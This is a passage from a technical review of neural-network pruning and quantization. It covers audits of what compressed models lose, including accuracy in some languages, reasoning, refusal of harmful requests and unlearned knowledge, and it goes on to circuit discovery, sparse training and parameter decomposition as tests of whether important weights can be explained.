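Defenders of criteria that take little compute can accept nearly all of this. Evci says he aims to find a group of weights whose joint deletion does little harm, rather than to approximate the effect of deleting each one. The effect of deleting a weight depends on which others are missing, so no single number could give its importance for every cut. Judged by the harm of joint deletion, Wanda is a very good method. It quickly selects half of LLaMA-2-70B's weights, and deleting them raises perplexity by less than one point.

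The defence is sound for compression, but it limits what the comparisons can establish about particular weights. Successful pruning shows that the model can work without the removed weights as a group, but not that each one is unimportant. A remaining weight may substitute for a removed one, and another method might have kept the removed weight and pruned its substitute. The near-tie between masks in the OPTIMA experiments is compatible with several different sets of weights being about equally removable.

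A lower average loss also doesn't identify the weights behind any particular ability. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss at those tokens by 3. The average loss then rises by only 0.0003. Wanda and SparseGPT have perplexities of 7.26 and 7.22 on LLaMA-7B, a difference of 0.0055 in average loss, which is about as much as losing 18 such abilities would add.

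Accuracy on a broad test has the same weakness. After the pair method removed half its blocks, Llama-3.3-70B kept most of its MMLU score, but its GSM8K score fell from 76.7% to zero. Llama-3.1-8B also scored zero on GSM8K after the method removed 8 blocks, but retraining without restoring any of them brought it back to 66.4%, close to the original 70.0%. So even a fall to zero doesn't show that the model's arithmetic ability was located in the missing blocks.

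## Audits of what compressed models can no longer do

A compressed model can keep nearly the same average score as the original yet do much worse on particular kinds of input. To find such losses, some researchers audit compressed models whose average scores look intact. They run the compressed model and the original on the same inputs and compare the results by group, by ability or one input at a time.

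Even without compression, two networks trained from different random starting points give different answers to some inputs. An auditor needs to know this baseline rate of disagreement.

### Images on which pruned networks disagree

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) audited compressed image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* For each type of compression, they trained a separate set of 30 networks on ImageNet. They pruned by gradually removing the weights with the smallest magnitudes during training. They called a test image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common answer among 30 uncompressed ones. They also tested whether each of the 1,000 classes had gained or lost accuracy relative to the average.

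| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different answer, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (32 bits) | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8 bits, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Rounding from 32 to 16 bits barely changes a network, so most of the 2,019 disagreements in the 16-bit row probably come from chance differences between two sets of 30 networks. About 50 classes, or 5%, would also pass the significance test by chance. Given both baselines, there is little sign of uneven harm at 30% sparsity. At 50%, uneven harm is clear in the classes but hardly visible in the number of images, and at 90% it is clear in both.

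Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones the networks disagreed on. Of the images with disagreement, 59% contained several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab, compared with 9%. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20%, compared with 9%, so a changed answer is not always a worse one. But pruning also did more damage on unusual inputs whose labels were not in doubt. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was about 5% lower than the unpruned network's on ordinary images and 40% lower on images with one type of artificial noise.

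Magnitude pruning uses no calibration data, so an unrepresentative sample can't explain these losses. But the networks kept training while they were pruned, and training minimises the average loss, which rare kinds of image have little effect on.

### Texts on which pruned networks disagree

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit in *As easy as PIE* on two older language models: BERT, a transformer often used to classify text, and BiLSTM, a recurrent network. They trained 9,840 models, using four collections of text, eight pruning methods and 30 training runs per setting. One task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives the share of examples on which pruning changed BERT's most common answer, for the three methods that alternate pruning with further training.

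| Score | 20% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times gradient | 3% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Magnitude | 3% | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| Random | 4% | 11% | 17% | 66% |

At 50% sparsity, deleting weights at random changed about twice as many answers as deleting them by either of the other scores. The 66% is what we would expect if the pruned model gave the same answer to every question.

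Tropeano and colleagues describe the affected texts as longer and more complex, but on this task, averaged over the pruning methods, they were at most 2% longer and had at most 6% more difficult words. They also didn't come mainly from rare classes. In the two collections with many classes, they were spread over the classes in roughly the same way as the other texts, except in the most frequent classes. The stronger pattern was that they were concentrated among the examples on which the model made the largest errors early in training, so "hard for this model" describes them better than "rare". The experiments didn't include models that generate text, which need a different kind of audit because they have many abilities instead of one task.

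### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from a passage in its prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT and measured how much they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

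- For questions answered from memory, the limit was 30% or 40% sparsity, depending on the test.
- When the prompt included a passage with the answer, it rose to 50% or 60%.
- When the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted what the model had learned, and the task was to follow the passage, it was 70%.

The models could also still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt at 60% sparsity.

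Pruning may harm recall of facts more than copying from the prompt because a particular fact matters at very few tokens, so it hardly affects an average over calibration text, while copying is useful almost everywhere. But Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared larger models with smaller ones that had never been pruned. Recall seems to need more weights however one chooses them, so a better pruning criterion might narrow the gap without closing it.

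Moderate quantization does less damage. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested three models on 9,696 factual questions. At eight bits, the Qwen2.5 models lost less than half a point of accuracy. At four bits, most versions of the three models lost between 2.5 and 6 points. The losses were larger for facts the original model recalled less reliably. At four bits, Qwen2.5-7B still named every capital city correctly, but its accuracy on the names of people's mothers fell from 39% to 32–34%.

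The one collapse was Qwen2.5-14B's fall from 73% to 25% after four-bit GPTQ. On a second test, which required combining two facts, the same quantized version scored 23.3%, close to the original's 24.7%, so it's unclear how much knowledge it had lost. Llama 3 8B's score on the second test rose implausibly after four-bit AWQ, from 4.5% to 19.6%. Rounding can't have taught the model new facts. It may have changed how the model phrased its answers, or the original's score may have been too low for some other reason.

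Greater reliance on the prompt can be an advantage. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, removed half the weights of five language models with Wanda and SparseGPT and had them summarise news, contracts and medical abstracts. Automatic measures of unsupported content favoured the pruned models significantly in 284 of 300 comparisons. People then compared 100 pairs of news summaries for each of two models. These are the numbers of pairs in which they judged each version to have more of a fault:

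| | Llama-2 7B, original | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Missing information | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The pruned models' summaries copied more of their wording from the source, which makes it harder to invent things. Pruning reduced invented content substantially for Llama-2 and negligibly for Mistral, but both pruned models left out more of the source. Whether the pruned or the original version is better therefore depends on the use.

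### Multi-step reasoning

Long chains of reasoning are a harder test for a compressed model than short answers, because errors build up as the model continues from its own output. Most importance scores are computed on a fixed calibration text, so they don't measure this buildup, and neither does perplexity.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. With the best method, storing the weights in four bits lowered average accuracy by about one point or less, except in the smallest model, which lost 1.4 points. At three bits, the smallest model lost 10.7 points with GPTQ and 16.6 with AWQ. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on school arithmetic.

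*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning tests with general ones, such as tests of common sense. The table gives changes in average accuracy (in points) and in the length of the written reasoning.

| Model and method | Reasoning, 4 bits | General, 4 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits | General, 3 bits | Length, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | −0.9 | −3.0 | −5.4 | −2.7 | +49% |
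| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | +0.7 | −0.3 | −26.8 | −3.3 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, GPTQ | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.7 | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B, AWQ | −0.7 | −1.3 | −6.4 | −4.3 | +33% |

Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, and most of the four-bit results show no clear effect. The three-bit differences for the small model are too large to dismiss. On the general tests alone, GPTQ and AWQ look about equally good there, but AWQ lost five times as much accuracy in reasoning.

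The extra length can cancel the gain in speed. On one set of reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at full precision and 292 seconds at four bits, even though it produced each token faster. Liu and colleagues had found no increase in length when the loss of accuracy was small. Both groups found that heavy rounding lengthens the reasoning of small models. At four bits, Lian and colleagues mostly measured modest increases, such as 8% for Qwen3-4B with AWQ.

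Very large models show the same pattern at lower precision. In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025), rounding DeepSeek-V3 to about four bits lowered its average score by 1.4%, and rounding to about two bits lowered it by 14.7%. At two bits, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 57.9% to 31.3%, while its accuracy on a set of easier problems fell only from 93.3% to 85.3%. At moderate levels of compression, pruning seems to do more harm than quantization. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two comparisons in which quantized models kept most of their reasoning ability while pruned ones lost much of it.

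### Less common languages

Calibration text is usually English, so a layer-based score can undervalue weights that matter in other languages. Suppose one input to a layer is 5 at Swahili tokens and 0 elsewhere, while another is always 1. If 1% of the calibration tokens are Swahili, the mean squares of the two inputs are 0.25 and 1. Given two weights of equal size, one on each input, Wanda deletes the one on the first input. In Swahili text, the mean squares are 25 and 1, so deleting that weight causes 25 times as much squared error as deleting the other would.

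Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found that after Wanda removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, the model's accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. Most of the damage did not show up in multiple-choice tests. Averaged over nine languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model had to write the answer, but only from 90.0% to 86.8% when it had to choose among four.

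To find out whether the answers were gone, Wen and colleagues took questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. For 39% of these in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still chose it from the list. For these questions, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions instead of first. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was correct for 57.0% of questions with the original model and 56.3% with the pruned one. On a smaller set of questions, adding one solved example to the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

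Some of the measured loss may be a change in the style of the answers. In the researchers' example, the question is when the Azores were discovered. The original model answers "Around 1427". The pruned model's answer, "the 15th century", is true but less precise, and it counts as wrong. A solved example shows the model what kind of answer is wanted, which may be part of why it helps so much.

Evidence is mixed on which languages lose the most performance under compression. *UniComp* (2026), which evaluates several types of compression, gives LLaMA-3.1-8B scores of 99.9 for knowledge and 90.1 for multilingual performance after GPTQ, and 83.7 for knowledge and 68.2 for multilingual performance after Wanda. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, and languages with little training text did not consistently lose more than widely used ones. If calibration data are the cause, changing them should help,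 and in *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), calibrating in several languages gave the lowest average perplexity across ten languages. GPTQ was more sensitive than AWQ to the choice of calibration language, which is consistent with GPTQ estimating more from the calibration data.

### Refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so perplexity and typical calibration samples reveal little about them.

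Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. He measured text quality mainly by similarity to reference answers, and used another language model to judge whether each response was a refusal. In seven of the 11 versions rounded to four bits with AWQ or GPTQ, quality fell by less than two points or rose, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The smallest of these drops in refusals was in Mistral-7B with GPTQ, and the largest was in Llama 3.2 1B.

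Quantizing models to between four and eight bits in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, changed the judged refusal rate by less than three points. Since this includes four-bit versions, the number of bits alone can't explain the losses. One possible reason is that AWQ and GPTQ fit their adjustments to calibration text. But the text quality of Llama 3.2 1B unexpectedly rose by more than eight points after rounding, which suggests that something else, such as the prompt format, may have differed between the runs. *SafeStart* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal in which rounding the weights made little difference to the safety of most models.

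Pruning can weaken refusal at low sparsity. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B was given harmful requests that it had refused before magnitude pruning. It complied with 9% of them at 10% sparsity and 14% at 20% sparsity. For models that also process images, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a sharp change between 30% and 50% sparsity with Wanda. That study counts incoherent replies separately from harmful ones, which matters because a model that produces nonsense has stopped refusing but doesn't help someone with a harmful purpose.

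Removing whole layers had larger effects. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that it lowered refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51% in several families of small models. Whether retraining restored refusals depended on the training data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples restored both kinds of refusal, while a method that left those examples out produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. An audit using only one type of prompt would have made the second model look either much worse or much better, depending on the type.

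### Small updates that rounding can undo

Fine-tuning often changes each weight very little, and rounding can erase such changes. On a grid with step 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.32 to 0.33 still rounds to 0.3. The rounded value changes only if the weight crosses the midpoint between two grid values, as when a move from 0.345 to 0.355 changes it from 0.3 to 0.4. If weights lie at random positions between grid values, a shift of 0.01 crosses a midpoint about one time in ten. With eight bits instead of four over the same range, the step is 16 times smaller, about 0.006, so every shift of 0.01 changes the rounded value.

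Quantization can undo unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to remove particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text. They usually keep the changes to the weights small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can erase small changes. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. Models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average after unlearning, but 83% once their weights were rounded to four bits.

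The clearest comparison comes from a model trained on the Harry Potter novels. The scores below are for one unlearning method and measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book, with 100 meaning identical text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

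The last row is a control, showing that rounding alone doesn't produce the text. The effect varied between methods, and for another method the score rose only from 0 to 17.9. Rounding to four bits also restored much of the related knowledge that unlearning had accidentally damaged, as we would expect if rounding was undoing the whole update.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to weights that round to the same value before and after unlearning, and *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar derivation. This explains why most weights lose their update, but it doesn't account for the few that cross a rounding boundary. Those weights move by a full step, ten times the original shift in the example above, so the average change across many weights can be about the same as before rounding. Rounding does destroy the fine pattern of the update, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the effect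 of the fine-tuning depends on that pattern.

GPTQ and AWQ, which use calibration data, didn't prevent the reversal. They gave much the same results as simple rounding, presumably because they try to preserve outputs on general text, where the models before and after unlearning behave alike. Larger unlearning updates can survive quantization. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model, which kept the matching score at about 16 after four-bit rounding, although with one version of their method the model lost nearly all its accuracy on tests of truthfulness and general facts. The method in *KUDA* (2026) also produced forgetting that largely survived rounding to four and eight bits.

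The four-bit GGUF models in Kadadekar's audit kept almost all their refusals. Training a model to refuse is also fine-tuning, so this result is evidence against the claim that four-bit rounding generally undoes fine-tuning.

### From a loss to the weights behind it

An audit can show what a model has lost, but not which weights were responsible. The 21-point fall in Swahili may have happened because Wanda deleted weights the model used only for Swahili, or because it deleted weights used for every language and other weights could compensate better in English. Or the model may still have most of what it needs for Swahili, with small errors elsewhere moving the right answer from first place to third. The results with repeated sampling favour this last explanation for many of the questions, but they are based on the model's outputs and don't show where the errors are.

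One direct test is to restore some of the deleted weights and repeat the audit. If restoring a small group brought back the model's ability in Swahili, while restoring the same number of random weights from the same layers did not, that group would be a good candidate for the deleted weights that Swahili depended on. But those weights might support Swahili only in combination with others that pruning left in place.

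## Circuit discovery and sparse training as tests of whether important weights can be explained

Researchers who study circuits often run restoration experiments like the one just described, though usually on activations instead of weights. Many of their tools are pruning tools with a different target, so their results bear on whether a person can explain the weights that have high importance scores.

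### Activation patching and its cheap estimate

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two sentences, here the one about Mary and John from the name task and a version with the names swapped, so that the right answer is "John". The researcher then runs the model on the first sentence again, but gives one head or neuron the activation it had on the second. If the model's output shifts towards "John", that head or neuron carries information about which name is right.

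Each part needs its own run on each prompt, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, so testing 10,000 neurons on 100 prompts takes a million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × g

Here, a is the part's activation on the first prompt, a′ is its activation on the second, and g is the gradient of the model's preference with respect to that activation. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If a′ is zero, the formula becomes −a × g, which is the first-order Taylor score that Molchanov and colleagues used to prune filters.

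The estimate also has the weaknesses of a first-order score. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated with true effects for the connections between a model's parts, and the estimates explain only 27% of the variation in the true effects. The paper also concludes from the line of best fit, which has a slope of 0.53, that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. That conclusion is doubtful because the correlation is about 0.52, so the slope would be about the same if the estimates and true effects were equally spread out.

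Large errors can also cause attribution patching to miss important parts. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that have this effect. For example, if a head already gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, a small change to its query barely moves the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the whole query might move all of it.

The remedies resemble those for pruning scores. One variant averages the gradient at several points between a and a′. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead flags the heads whose estimates look unreliable and corrects only those estimates, using second derivatives much as Optimal Brain Damage did for pruning.

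### Pruning for one task

Another approach is to learn which connections to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) freezes the model's weights and gives every connection between parts of the model a mask value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the masks so that few connections remain and the output on the task stays close to the original model's. The connections whose final mask values exceed a threshold, such as 0.5, make up the circuit. The procedure adapts CoFi, a method for compressing models. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first uses attribution patching to discard connections with low scores, then trains masks on the rest.

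A circuit researcher looks for the parts of a model that perform one task and tries to remove the rest. An engineer compressing the model has to keep the parts that serve other tasks too, because the model's average loss must be preserved. In the earlier example with three weights, magnitude pruning would remove the dose-unit weight A first, while a search for the circuit that writes dose units should remove it last.

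The two groups also replace what they remove with different things. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.2 on the "Mary" prompt, 4.8 on the "John" prompt and 5 on average over ordinary text, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the preference for "Mary". On the "Mary" prompt, setting the neuron to zero lowers that preference by 2.6, setting it to its mean lowers it by 0.1, and giving it the activation from the other prompt lowers it by 0.2. The network relies on the neuron as a near-constant, but the neuron carries little information about which name is right. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses the other prompt's activation for this reason. Zeros can push the network into a range that never occurs in use, so the researcher can't tell whether the connection mattered or the input was unfamiliar. By contrast, an engineer can replace a removed part with a constant at most.

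### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen ablation can understate what a part normally does, because later parts may repair some of the damage. The first known example came from the name task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when researchers remove all three, two later heads that normally suppress the copied name mostly stop, because they no longer have a copied name to suppress. This accounts for 39% of the repair. Other heads act as backups and start to promote the name themselves, by a different mechanism.

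As an example of the first effect, suppose the name movers add 3 to the score of "Mary" and the opposing heads subtract 1, for a total of 2. After the name movers are removed, the opposing heads subtract only 0.2, so the total becomes −0.2. The drop of 2.2 is less than the 3 that the name movers had contributed.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families when single attention heads were removed and the models were tested on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcompensated for the missing head. One cause is the normalization before the output step. Removing a head with a large output vector shortens the summed vector, so normalization scales up the other components' outputs.

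The drop of 2.2 is the relevant figure for an engineer who plans to remove the name movers but not their backups. The figure of 3 is closer to the name movers' ordinary role, which matters more to someone trying to explain the network. For that purpose, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a part does nothing.

### Superposition

A weight with a large effect may also be hard to explain, because networks seem to represent more features than they have channels, which is called superposition. Suppose a network stores three features in two channels, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron that reads the first channel with a weight of 2 receives 2 when the first feature is present and −1 when either of the others is. This works well enough if features rarely occur together, since a ReLU turns the −1 into zero. But the weight multiplies an input that carries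 all three features, so its importance score adds up its effects on all three. A complete description of the weight would have to cover three unrelated subjects, and could have to cover hundreds in a network with thousands of features.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, turned the weights of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into connections between features. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with features from a transcoder, a wider substitute for the MLP in which few units are active at once. They then calculated the about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and predicted tokens.

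Many of the large connections were useless or harmful. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to the predicted token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It exists because so many connections have to pass through a residual stream of only 256 channels.

To separate such connections from useful ones, Turner and colleagues used a descendant of Optimal Brain Damage:

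score = ½ × average over tokens of Var_p(a)

Here a lists how much the connection adds to the score of each possible next token, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence that removing the connection would cause. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, far less than magnitude pruning did at the same sparsity. Almost all of the tested connections at the very top of the ranking lowered the loss.

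This successfully compresses the expanded model but falls short as an explanation, because tens of millions of helpful connections remain, more than the number of parameters in the original transformer. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections helped on average, though many helped only slightly. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make much difference and suspect that they need different features.

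### Training with few weights

Gao and colleagues instead removed weights during training. After every step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Choosing weights by magnitude alone does badly when applied once to a finished network, but here the network can adjust to the deletions as it trains, and a zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough.

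They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a set loss, freezing every deleted part at its mean activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

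A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task while everything else is held at its mean activation, and necessary if the task fails when only the circuit is removed. The circuits passed both tests, but the necessity test is more informative because the masks had been trained to pass the sufficiency test.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. But the neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections to the network, only nine of which belong to this circuit.

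Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average until the model closes too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

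### Circuits that the search creates

Drori trained similar models on simple stories and also found smaller circuits in most cases. But *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) argues that the search can produce a circuit the model doesn't use. Drori ran the search on a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 parts. Choosing what to delete is evidently a kind of training, so the search can create new behaviours as well as find existing ones.

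In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The circuit search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. But many of the circuits from 77 successful searches were almost always wrong on those same-gender sentences.

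Normalization explains part of this. Deleting most of the network shortens the final vector, and normalization then magnifies the small contributions that remain, as it does in self-repair. When Drori held the normalization scaling at its original values, the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger.

He set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their mean, so his results don't directly refute their circuits. He switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later thought the mean might have been more faithful. His objection doesn't apply to the prediction about long lists, because Gao and colleagues confirmed that prediction in the unpruned model.

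### A rule for each weight

The rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim collected for single weights need no search for circuits. A language model writes each rule as a short Python function, such as "the token is *import* or *from*", and they test it by restoring the deleted weight in some places only. If D is the rise in average loss when the weight is zero everywhere, then

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight active only where the rule holds) / D

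inverse = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight active only where the rule fails) / D

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight active only where the rule holds reduces that rise to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it active only where the rule doesn't hold leaves a rise of 0.00095, the inverse is 0.05, and the score is 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes rules like "always".

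The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights with a passing rule. In the last column, a rule passed only if the average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
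| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of nonzero weights that can be explained is about six times higher in the sparse model. But only about 2% of the sparse model's weights are nonzero, so the dense model probably has several times as many explainable weights, scattered among a far larger number that nobody can explain.

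In the sparse models, important weights are somewhat more likely to be explainable. Roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal raises the loss most have a reliable rule, a higher share than among the rest. Some of this difference may be noise, since weights with tiny effects are hard to score. The dense models have hardly any weights with such large effects.

The percentages also depend on the test. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed them by up to 30 points but never changed the order of the four models. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that matters "when the text is about a person" would fail the test. These limits apply to both sparse and dense models, so the percentages are a low estimate of how many weights have a short description.

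### Components spread over many weights

If single weights are hard to explain, the network's mechanisms might lie in patterns across weights. Here is another small layer:

output 1 = 3 × input 1 + 1 × input 2
output 2 = 1 × input 1 + 3 × input 2

The weight matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two components. The first adds twice the sum of the inputs to both outputs. The second adds input 1 minus input 2 to output 1 and subtracts the same difference from output 2. Every weight belongs to both components, so deleting any weight damages both. But when the two inputs are equal, the second component contributes nothing, so deleting it has no effect.

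Parameter decomposition looks for such components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each matrix into a sum of components, each of which reads one pattern and writes one pattern. A second network estimates how necessary each component is at each token. Training pushes the model to give the same predictions when any combination of the unnecessary components is partly or wholly removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

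This is stricter than deleting all the unnecessary components together. Two components that cancel each other, like the blocks that Jansen and colleagues look for, can be removed together but not one at a time. Removing such a pair is useful for compression, but it leaves two active parts of the network out of an explanation. Ordinary mask searches can remove these pairs, which may be how Drori's search found its nonsense circuit.

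Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Many of the components had recognisable roles. For example, one pair makes attention heads attend to recent tokens. The pair's weights are spread over several heads, so neither a single weight nor a single head would be the right unit for describing it.

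The decomposition is still rough. Running the model with only the necessary components raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. A longer search found combinations of "unnecessary" components that did much more damage to the predictions, raising the divergence from 0.8 to 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but expect theirs could withstand more.

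A deeper problem is that the same matrix has many decompositions. The small layer also splits into one component for each input, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer either version. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice by tying each component to a feature in the model's activations, and fits the component to the output of its own matrix. Cao and colleagues showed a language model texts on which a component was active, with one intruder among them. For a matrix of Gemma-2-2B, the language model identified the intruder 62% of the time with their components and 20% with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing. That method had been developed on a much smaller model, where its components did about as well on this kind of test as transcoder features.

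Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, obtained components using a method that compresses a matrix into the product of two sparse ones. They treated each link between the two as a unit. Like SparseGPT, the method minimises the layer reconstruction error. At equal accuracy, it needed less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives used, and its circuits usually had fewer connections. It worked on one matrix of a model with 27 billion weights. Having few connections makes a unit easier to inspect, but it doesn't establish that people can describe more of these units.

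### The wrong unit or the wrong training

These results may mean that a single weight is the wrong unit of explanation in an ordinary network. Superposition is a reason to expect this, and the rates of 1.5% and 0.4% are consistent with it. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do. This weakens the case that every explanation needs a new set of components, but it doesn't support explaining single weights, because each neuron has thousands of them.

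The other reading is that weights are hard to explain because ordinary training doesn't reward simple ones. In the story models, sparse training alone raised the rate from 1.5% to 9.6%, which supports this reading. Training can also simplify an existing model. Senthil Kumar alternated between pruning a behaviour's connections and training a small add-on to restore the behaviour. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best search with fixed weights in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of eight on average. Without the training, the same procedure gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32. But the circuits found with training belong to an altered model, and they explain the original only as far as the two models still work the same way.

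The first reading is better supported for the models people actually compress, all of which had ordinary training. Training can partly achieve what the second reading describes in small models, using a great deal of compute, but even there most nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Parameter components have not yet passed the held-out test used for single weights, so it is still unclear how much better they are. In an ordinary model, a high importance score is therefore a reason to keep a weight but only weak evidence that the weight has a short explanation. Even for the super weight, the explanation came from the activation spike and the attention sinks, not from the weight alone.

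## Circuits and features inside compressed models

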